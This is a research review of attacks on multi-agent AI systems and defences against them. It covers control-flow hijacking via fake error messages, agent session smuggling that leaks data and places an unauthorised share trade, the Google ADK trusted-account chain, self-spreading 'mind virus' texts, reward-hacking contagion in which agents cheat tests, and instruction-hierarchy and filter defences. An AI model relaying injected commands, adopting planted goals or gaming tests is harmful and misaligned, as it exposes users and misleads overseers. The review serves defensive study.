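Yang and colleagues use an attack called control-flow hijacking as the running example in their survey. The control flow of a multi-agent system is the order in which its agents act and the task each one gets. Many orchestrators set these as they go, based on reports from the agents they have already called. An attacker who can influence those reports can therefore influence which agent acts next and what it does.

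In the survey's example, which comes from a set of tests called CFH-Hard, outside content passes through honest agents until it reaches one with powerful tools, such as an agent that runs code or sends email. Each step can pass its own check:

| Step | Check at this step | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| A web agent opens a page | May this content enter the system? | The user's task requires reading web pages |
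| The web agent reports to the orchestrator | Is the message genuine and unaltered? | It is |
| The orchestrator gives a coding agent a follow-up task | Is this a reasonable next step? | It seems to follow from the report |
| The coding agent runs some code | May it do this for the agent that asked? | The orchestrator is entitled to give it such tasks |

The user never agreed to run a stranger's code, but none of these checks compares the last step with the first. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure, in which instructions or permissions pass from agent to agent and take effect outside their original purpose. To see the violation, someone has to trace both the origin of the request and the authority behind it through the whole run.

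An agent can erase the origin of a claim just by summarising it. A web agent might read a page claiming that a report requires a paid licence, then tell the orchestrator that the report requires one. To the orchestrator, the page's claim now looks like the web agent's own finding. The rewording may also make the text more persuasive, since Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text affected models more than the label showing its source.

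The coding agent is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler, because the only source of authority it can see is the orchestrator.

### Misleading the orchestrator

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested control-flow hijacking on three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT). Their attack exploits the status reports and error messages that agents use to coordinate. In the simplest version, a user asks to see a file, and the file contains text that imitates an error message. The file-reading agent reports the apparent error, and the orchestrator tries to fix it by having another agent run the file.

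This attack can work even if the file-reading agent doesn't obey the attacker. The agent does its job by reporting what it found, and the orchestrator trusts the report.

In the main experiment, a user asked the system to open a web page designed to make it download and run a harmful program. The program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer, but the researchers had changed the code-running agent so that it recorded the attempt and stopped. They tested three kinds of fake error with two wordings of the user's request, running each combination ten times. For comparison, they also tried three injection texts from earlier research and had the user ask directly for the harmful action.

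| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Earlier injection texts | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen (Magentic-One) | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen (Selector) | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen (Round Robin) | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

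GPT-4o never carried out the harmful action when the user asked for it directly, but systems running on it did so in 58–90% of the hijacking runs. The Gemini results are harder to interpret because those models often complied with direct requests too.

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45–64% across the five systems, but these don't always match the averages calculated from the rates for individual models. For AutoGen's Round Robin, the individual rates average about 77%, but the published average is 58%. The gap doesn't change the main finding, but it's a reason not to rely on the exact averages.

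Success also depended on how the attack was delivered and what it was meant to do. When a single page contained both the fake error and the harmful code, the average success rate in AutoGen was only 19–22%. When the page showed the text as an image, the rate was 27–36%. In Crew AI running entirely on GPT-4o, a web attack meant to steal personal data succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 62% for the remote-control attack. Stealing the data took more steps, so more could go wrong.

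Warnings can get lost between agents, just as the origin of a message can. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote a version with a comment that nobody should run it, and another agent ran it. One agent's refusal therefore doesn't protect the system if the orchestrator treats it as an obstacle to get around.

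The near-zero results for ordinary injection call for more caution because they come from three fixed texts that earlier researchers wrote for other systems. CAISI's AgentDojo experiment showed that new attacks can succeed much more often than old ones against the same model, so these three failures don't show that multi-agent systems resist injection. All four models tested also date from 2024.

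### Do agents obey other agents more readily than people?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared how models respond to malicious commands from people, documents and other agents. They built agents on 18 models available in July 2025 and tried to make them install malware on a test machine. In one set-up, the user gave the agent the command. In another, the agent retrieved a document containing the hidden command while answering an innocent question. In the multi-agent set-up, an agent without the tools to run the command read the document and passed the command to a second agent that had them.

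Of the 18 models, 17 ran the malware when the user asked, 15 ran it because of the document, and all 18 ran it when another agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to them than to people.

Their results give only weak support for that comparison. They counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in up to 18 attempts, so "100%" means that every model ran it at least once, not on every attempt. Since 17 of the 18 models also obeyed the user, a single model, Llama 4, accounts for the difference between users and agents.

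Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted a command hidden in a document when they read it themselves, but ran it when another agent passed it on. A model that resists an attack directly may therefore still follow it when another agent relays it.

However, the receiving agent in the multi-agent set-up may have complied because of its developer's description of its job, rather than because it trusted other agents. Its only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions and return the results, so it may have obeyed whoever sent the request. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give an agent with the same job the same command, labelled as coming from a user in some runs and from an agent in others.

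The risk to a company is much the same under either explanation, because many multi-agent systems include worker agents whose job is to follow the orchestrator's instructions. The user might not notice the attack, since they still got a correct answer to the original question whenever a document or another agent led a model to run the malware.

### A hostile partner in a genuine conversation

The sender can also be the attacker. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it called "agent session smuggling". In this attack, an agent delegates a task to a remote agent that has a genuine identity but is malicious. Before returning the result, the remote agent uses the open conversation to send the first agent its own requests.

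A2A allows this kind of exchange because a remote agent may need more details, such as the departure time in the routing example. A hostile agent can ask for other things in the same way, and can adapt each message to the previous answer, which a fixed web page or email can't do.

Unit 42 demonstrated the attack with a user's financial assistant and a malicious research assistant that it contacted over A2A. In one demonstration, the user looked up an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of apparently harmless questions. In response, the financial assistant gradually revealed the user's earlier conversation, its own instructions and details of its tools. The financial assistant's log contained 17 entries between the original request and the final answer.

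In the other demonstration, the research assistant supplied the news summary but also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. The attacker needed to know which tools the financial assistant had, and could have learned that from the first attack. Unit 42 could watch these exchanges in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news summary.

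Palo Alto Networks found no flaw in A2A itself and said the same technique could work with any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation over several turns. It said the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, and it had not seen the attack in the wild. The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it would work. The share trade went through only because the financial assistant could trade without asking its user.

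### The Google ADK repository

Even when a single organisation runs all the agents, one of them may be much more exposed to outsiders than the others. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a case in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which other companies use to build agents. Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, is one of the two researchers Google credited for the Gemini CLI flaws.

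The repository had a triage agent that read code changes proposed by outsiders and could only comment on and label them. It also had a more powerful agent for the project's maintainers, which responded only to comments from trusted accounts. But the triage agent posted its comments from a trusted account, so an outsider who could influence what it wrote could use it to give instructions to the maintainers' agent.

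The account check correctly confirmed that the comment came from a trusted account, but not whether a maintainer had decided to write it or a stranger's text had prompted it.

Lisichkin tested the link between the agents in a copy of the set-up, not in Google's repository. Another researcher had already made the real triage agent post text of their choosing. The full attack would have let an outsider edit maintainers' comments and make a malicious change look as if someone had reviewed and approved it. A maintainer would still have had to accept the change before it entered the ADK.

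Google received the report on June 2, 2026, and accepted it the next day. It later declined to pay a reward because the attack still depended on deceiving a maintainer, but it credited the finding publicly and made the repository more secure.

The same mistake reappeared in the repository the weekend after Lisichkin's initial discovery, when the project added an agent that analysed bug reports from the public and another that wrote code to fix them. The fixing agent was supposed to start only when a trusted person asked for it, but the analysing agent also posted from a trusted account. This version was potentially more serious because an attacker could have run commands on the machine and stolen credentials stored there. Lisichkin couldn't determine how much access those credentials gave, or whether an attacker could have used them to change the main code directly. Pillar says the problem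 has since been mitigated.

Pillar calls this the first real-world case of one agent being used to attack another in a production system, but that claim is hard to accept. Bankrbot had already moved a large sum of cryptocurrency in May after reading a post by Grok, and nobody is known to have carried out the full ADK attack on Google's own systems. By the categories used earlier, the ADK case is a confirmed vulnerability.

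### When authority passes from one protocol to another

Authority can also pass between protocols, because one agent often uses both A2A and MCP. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. In his preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), he uses the title term for attacks that enter through one protocol and gain abilities available only through another.

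*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes an attack that exploits trust between agents. The paper is an Internet-Draft from June 2026, a working document with no official standing as a standard. In its example, an injected instruction causes an agent to use an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. Finally, the second agent deals with an outside company under the first agent's identity. A security team that examined each protocol separately could miss this chain. The draft doesn't report a test of the attack and leaves the subject for further analysis.

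In October 2026, Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed flaws he had reported in their MCP servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the five as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. According to Mohiuddin, five MCP servers run by the US federal government, including one for veterans' benefit claims, had unresolved findings.

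All five organisations had the same type of flaw, server-side request forgery, in which an MCP server accepts all or part of a web address from an agent and sends a request there without properly checking where it leads. Anyone who can influence the agent may then be able to make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. In JPMorgan's case, one tool checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, but a related tool fetched any address it received.

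The evidence is strongest for the flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. Google rated it 8.0 out of 10 and credited Mohiuddin with finding it. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) notes that either an attacker or a malicious prompt could trigger it. Much of what is known about the other four cases comes from Mohiuddin's own account.

Mohiuddin had predicted in May that unrelated teams would make this mistake, and Stanciuc quotes him calling the reports "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". The reports show that the mistake occurs in very different organisations, but working out how common it is would also require knowing how many servers he examined without finding it.

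The reports are much weaker evidence for protocol pivoting. Server-side request forgery is an established type of web security flaw, and an attacker can exploit it through MCP alone. It could be the first step in Mohiuddin's chain, but the five fixes are not evidence that attackers can complete the later steps, in which one agent passes its authority to another.

### A new class of attack, or prompt injection by another route?

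Several of these researchers present their findings as new. Mohiuddin's preprint calls protocol pivoting a "new attack class". Triedman and colleagues say that control-flow hijacking is distinct from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination of the whole system rather than the reasoning of one agent. They also argue that it works where known injection texts fail. Lisichkin argues more practically from the ADK case that a security review of one agent at a time would have missed the problem, because each agent was defensible by itself.

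Most of these attacks can also reasonably be called prompt injection. A fake error message on a web page is an instruction planted in material that an agent was meant only to read, and Mohiuddin's own example begins with an injected instruction. Triedman and colleagues describe their attack as an instance of the confused deputy, a problem known decades before language models. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat malicious instructions passed between agents as prompt injection carried by communication. They argue that failures which look different often have the same cause, a missing separation between parts of the system. In June, Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft also described protocol pivoting more modestly, as a "lateral-movement pattern". Lateral movement is the usual term for an intruder's progress from one compromised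 system to the next.

Yang and colleagues offer a way to test such claims, which is to remove the interaction between agents and see what happens to the attack. If it works just as well, the multi-agent system has merely inherited a weakness of single agents. If it works less well, the interaction amplified it. If it stops working altogether, the combination of agents created it. (They treat harms such as collusion separately, since these can't exist without several agents.)

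That test gives different results for the cases in this section. The ADK attack needed both agents, because an outsider could start the maintainers' agent only through the triage agent's trusted account. Server-side request forgery needs no second agent. It isn't yet clear whether control-flow hijacking needs one. Triedman and colleagues compared different attack texts within the same multi-agent systems, but the test requires comparing the same text with and without the handoff. Lupinacci and colleagues came closer, and found three models on which the attack succeeded only after a handoff, but they also changed the receiving agent's job.

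The name matters mainly because it affects how defenders respond. A company that thinks of control-flow hijacking only as prompt injection might concentrate on the agent that reads outside material and train it never to follow instructions found there. That agent could pass every test and still faithfully report a fake error to the orchestrator. The orchestrator can't ignore error reports, because responding to them is part of its job.

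## How far can one compromised agent affect the others?

In simulations from 2024, one compromised agent could eventually affect every other agent in the system. In tests on 2026 models, some models readily passed harmful content on, while others refused every time.

Most of the attacks in the previous section needed only one handoff, from an exposed agent to a more powerful one, but a compromised agent can have wider effects. It may send a message that other agents repeat, so that each recipient becomes a new sender. It may also write to a memory that other agents read later, or change the result of a group decision, such as a vote, by taking part in it.

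### Messages that agents pass on

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that could read images. In each round, the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair asked a question about an image from its memory, and the other answered and stored the image. The researchers planted a single manipulated image in one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents were giving harmful answers.

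They also worked out when this kind of spread dies out. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when asking a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in any one round. Only half the agents ask questions in a given round, so the share changes at the rate

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is the new carriers and the second is the carriers that recover. If β is greater than 2γ, a small share c grows until it settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, three-quarters of the agents end up carrying the image. If β is 2γ or less, the image eventually disappears.

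An agent recovered when newer images pushed the planted image out of its limited memory, so a larger memory made recovery slower. A larger population gave little protection, because the number of rounds needed to reach the agents grows only with the logarithm of their number. If every question passed the image on and no agent recovered, reaching a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

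This set-up favoured the attacker. All the agents used the same model, so an image that worked on one worked on nearly all of them. The agents also interacted with each other at random.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that chatted in random pairs. They compromised one agent at the start with text that agents then copied to one another. The text reached every agent in about five turns in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest.

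But this happened only when the text also manipulated the agents' memory system. Before each reply, that system retrieved three memories, chosen partly by the importance ratings the model had given them. Without manipulation, GPT-4o gave the planted text an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the text stopped spreading after three turns. With manipulation, the rating was always 10.

In a separate test, Lee and Tiwari arranged agents in a line. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages than when all of them saw the full history. With partial histories, the attack stopped if even one agent failed to pass the text on.

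### Spread among newer models

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested ideas and goals that, once adopted by an agent, lead it to pass them on to other agents. The researchers used an automated search to find versions that spread well.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send direct messages. Another agent counted as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, generally spread more easily.

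In one run, Gemini agents stopped their coding work and began writing files and scripts for the new cause. They left a protected objective for one that nobody had authorised, which is fairly direct evidence of goal hijacking between agents. Yang and colleagues had found such evidence to be sparse. However, seriously harmful actions were rare.

The second experiment was closer to a large, loose network. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, keeping only their files. The planted texts contained instructions such as to post an advertisement, delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script.

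How often an agent passed the text on depended heavily on where the agent stored it. If the text went into a file that the harness loaded into the agent's instructions at every session, the agent passed it on in 55% of later encounters. If it went into any other file, the agent did so in 17%, mostly because it never brought the text up again. The spread grows when each agent infects more than one other on average, which requires meeting at least two others at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

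More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the text directly into its instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread the text less, largely because they lost track of it while working. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

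Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. They searched for a text that would spread well on the copy through posts alone, but didn't find one. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such texts, but none was very successful. These results fit their description of the threat as real but currently limited.

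### How the pattern of connections changes reach

The damage also depends on which agents can message each other. NetSafe, first released in 2024, was an early study of this, and Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the pattern of connections affects how far an attack reaches. In a more recent coding experiment, in *Mind Viruses*, the ideology rarely reached the rest of the agents when the compromised agent could contact only one other, because that agent had to adopt the ideology and then spread it.

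An attacker can do much more damage through some connections between agents than through others. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested this by corrupting individual channels in networks of eight shapes, using five open-weight models. An attack counted as successful only if the system gave the right answer without it and a wrong one with it. On average, the most vulnerable 20% of channels accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. Corrupting a channel has little effect if the recipient can get the same information elsewhere, but it can determine the system's answer if that channel is the only source.

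Adding connections can make a system either safer or less safe. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured how often agents carried out harmful tasks. They compared a single agent with a chain, a star (in which the others connect through a central agent) and a mesh (in which every agent can contact every other). On OS-Harm, a test of computer use, the single agent had the lowest rate:

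| Arrangement | Harmful tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 4.5% |
| Star | 9.1% |
| Mesh | 13.6% |
| Chain | 15.9% |

On BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents, the mesh carried out fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, which carried out 10.0%. Hagag and colleagues explain that agents in a mesh can see the whole task, so they can refuse it while planning. The mesh refused 78% of tasks this way. In a third test, on writing harmful code, the chain refused only 8.1% of tasks during planning and carried out 42.5%.

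### Why removing the first agent may not be enough

Shutting down the first compromised agent stops it from sending more messages but doesn't undo what it has already changed. Suppose a research agent saves a false claim in shared notes, a planning agent builds a schedule on it, and a third agent makes bookings from the schedule. Shutting down the research agent and deleting its note leaves the schedule and the bookings in place.

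Yang and colleagues add that a compromised agent may leave behind two less obvious remnants, namely other agents that it started and that inherited its memory, and permissions that it passed on and that remain valid after it has gone. Jing and colleagues warn that an attack is much harder to undo when agents are connected and share memory than when there is only one agent. Researchers have studied this kind of recovery much less than they have studied how attacks spread.

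*Mind Viruses* provides direct evidence that an infection can persist without the agent that started it. The first compromised agent took part only in the first set of encounters, yet some texts survived up to ten handovers, through agents that had never met the first one. The content often changed along the way. One text promoting American dominance turned into advice about the software the agents ran on. Infection rates stayed about the same even as the original ideology faded, so an investigator who searched for the attacker's original wording could miss later versions that were still spreading.

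### Group decisions

Developers sometimes have several agents vote, assuming that a few bad ones can't outvote the rest. Suppose seven agents vote on whether to approve a payment, and an attacker controls three of them.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem Byzantine fault tolerance. The faulty members may stay silent, lie, or tell different members different things. By a classical result, the honest members of a group of n can be sure of reaching the same decision only if fewer than n/3 members are faulty. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two faulty members but not three.

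The reason is that a member can't wait for everyone to reply. If f of the n members are faulty, all f may stay silent, so an honest member has to be able to decide after n − f replies. But the silent members might be honest ones with slow connections, in which case f of the replies could be false. The honest replies are sure to outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f. In a group of seven, at least three of the five replies are honest if two members are faulty, but possibly only one of the four replies is honest if three are faulty.

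Exceeding this limit removes the guarantee, but the attacker doesn't necessarily win. If a trusted program collects exactly one vote from each agent and the four honest agents agree, they still win by four votes to three. But the attacker then needs to change only one more vote, and the tests by He and colleagues showed that altered messages can sway a group's answer.

An attacker may also be able to add voters. Yang and colleagues point out that a limit on the share of bad agents means little unless the system controls who can join and who counts as a member.

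Even without an attacker, agreement between agents may be weak evidence that they are right. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of making a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, like a single agent. Shared instructions or a shared source can have the same effect, so one poisoned document might mislead the whole group. Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which agents led a group to a false belief using only statements that were individually true.

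### Spread without an attacker

Bad behaviour can spread even if nobody is trying to spread it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check. Agents received programming problems with one wrong test that correct code would always fail. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete properly.

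When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether it had passed. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

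These results don't hold for every model or task. The first 14 of the 17 experiments, including those with networks, used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the network experiments, no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

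This isn't goal hijacking, but an attacker who controlled one agent could exploit the same tendency by submitting bad work that passes an automated check and letting the other agents copy it.

### How much depends on having several agents?

Vaid argues that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misconduct, but one of the study's comparisons suggests that other agents are only part of the cause. All 84 agents cheated when the record attributed an accepted cheat to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when it attributed the same cheat to the agent's own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore came from having an accepted example in the context, and attributing the example to a teammate made the effect somewhat stronger.

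Agents didn't need teamwork to start cheating either. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Comparisons like these are uncommon. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, a single agent could have suffered the same failure, so the researchers could have tested whether having several agents made it worse. Only six of the 21 included a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works in a multi-agent system, but not that the system is more vulnerable than a single agent would be.

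The audit also found that success rates measured different things. If an attack converts six agents out of ten in every run, its success rate is 60% per agent but 100% per run. Vaid's sample size of 20,111 agents counts the same agent again in each round, so the 9,167 counted in the network experiment were 2,292 distinct agents.

In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the researchers decided in advance which agents would be in the system. The other two let agents start new agents, but only to a limited extent and under a single administrator. These tests therefore provide little evidence about open marketplaces, where an attacker could keep registering new agents after the operator removed the first.

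## Can models and filters be made to resist injected instructions?

Developers have made models much harder to hijack, and filters can catch some of the attacks that would still work. But most of these defences have failed when skilled attackers could study them and keep trying. They all aim to stop an agent from acting on injected instructions, while the measures in the next section limit the harm it can do if it follows them.

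### Marking outside text as data

The simplest defences change only the context. In spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft researchers, the harness marks outside text, for instance with special characters, and the developer instructs the model to treat marked text as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads the request last. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting together with Prompt Shields, a classifier for detecting injections.

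Neither technique requires any training, and both look very effective against known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested them against AgentDojo's existing attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. But nothing forces the model to respect the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its label, which suggests that the marks are a weak barrier.

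### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some sources more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result.

The training used two kinds of examples. In some, the lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher-ranking one, as when a user asks a car-sales chatbot to reply in Spanish, and the model learned to follow both. In the others, the two conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. Resistance to attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although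 the training included no jailbreak examples. But the training also made the model sometimes refuse or ignore harmless requests.

OpenAI published a newer version of this training in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Their rule goes through the sources from highest to lowest. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, and Bᵢ the set still allowed after considering that source. B₀ contains every possible response. Then

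Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model therefore follows a lower-ranking instruction only when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this rule wouldn't stop every hijack. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page tells the agent to email a file to a stranger, the agent could do both without disobeying the user. The rule protects users only if the model also treats their requests as excluding actions they didn't ask for.

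Guo and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and is rewarded for successful ones, making them more likely. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed it. A second model, the attacker, writes a conflicting low-ranking message, tests it on the current version of the first model and revises it, so the attacks become harder to resist as the first model improves.

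Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5 Mini. Its average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed injection attacks against agents, its score rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The trained model did as well as before on science and maths, but it beat an older OpenAI model in 66% of chat comparisons, down from 71%. The training also had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without these requests, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

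Ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because a model trained this way gives more weight to any text with a high-ranking label. This is a particular problem in multi-agent systems, where text from a web page can reach a worker agent inside a genuine message from the orchestrator. Even with perfect labels, ranking makes the model prefer higher-ranked text but does not separate that text from the rest (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*).

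### Preference training

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers to the same input. In a method called SecAlign, the input contains an injected instruction. The good answer does what the user asked, and the bad one follows the injected instruction.

For each answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model now, divided by its probability before training. The training reduces this quantity:

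−log σ(β[r(good) − r(bad)])

Here β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Both r values start at zero, so the quantity starts at log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

Meta used this approach to build Meta SecAlign, a model on which AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. The method may teach the model to ignore outside requests that it should follow, such as those in a colleague's email that the user has asked it to act on.

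The more recent *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines preference training with a five-level ranking of sources. It subtracts a margin inside the σ function of the training loss. The margin grows with the distance between the two conflicting ranks, so training most strongly discourages the model from letting a very low-ranked source override a very high-ranked one. The method also adds a signal for the source's rank to the numerical representation of every token. The harness assigns this signal, so imitating the style of a trusted message does not change it, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

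### Training against an automated attacker

A fixed collection of attacks soon stops being useful for training, so OpenAI trains attackers too. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for the agent in the Atlas browser. An attacker model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before finalizing it. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker better at this, and OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still succeed.

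Unlike outsiders, the attacker can see the agent's full reasoning. In one simulated attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's boss. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new class of attacks and released the update to all Atlas users, but a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

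OpenAI's current attacker, GPT-Red, dates from July 2026. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant), then used it in training GPT-5.6. The company credits GPT-Red with a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest test of direct injection. When it disclosed GPT-Red, OpenAI also said that its previous models were "highly vulnerable" to the attacks (The Hacker News, 2026), although precursors of GPT-Red had been part of the training since GPT-5.3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

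GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, according to TechRepublic. The model had trained against GPT-Red, so this result partly measures how well it learned to resist that particular attacker. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to use images, so the training may leave the model more exposed to both kinds of attack.

OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded more often, 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the hardest of the three to hijack in this test but the easiest in the Gray Swan comparison, so which model looks safest to a company depends on the test it uses.

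### Filters for inputs and actions

A filter is a separate program that can block an attack even if the model would have followed the injected instructions. The usual input filter is a classifier, often a small language model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. It scores each email or web page, and the harness blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

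Anthropic tested its browser agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, against an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reports a similar effect in coding for a later model, Opus 4.8, where safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%.

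OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is sceptical of relying on input filters. The company finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Filters usually miss these attacks because the injected text looks like an ordinary business message. To catch one, a filter would have to detect that a plausible email is deceptive, often without the necessary context.

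Other filters examine what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. A research system called MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. The second run adds to the cost of every task.

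### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one item in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter detects 99% of hostile items but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million items:

- 100 are hostile, and the filter catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

That makes 10,098 alerts, of which 99 are real, or about one in 100. In general, if p is the share of hostile items, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

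dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Catching more hostile items barely changes the result. A filter that caught every hostile item would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. To make half the alerts real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

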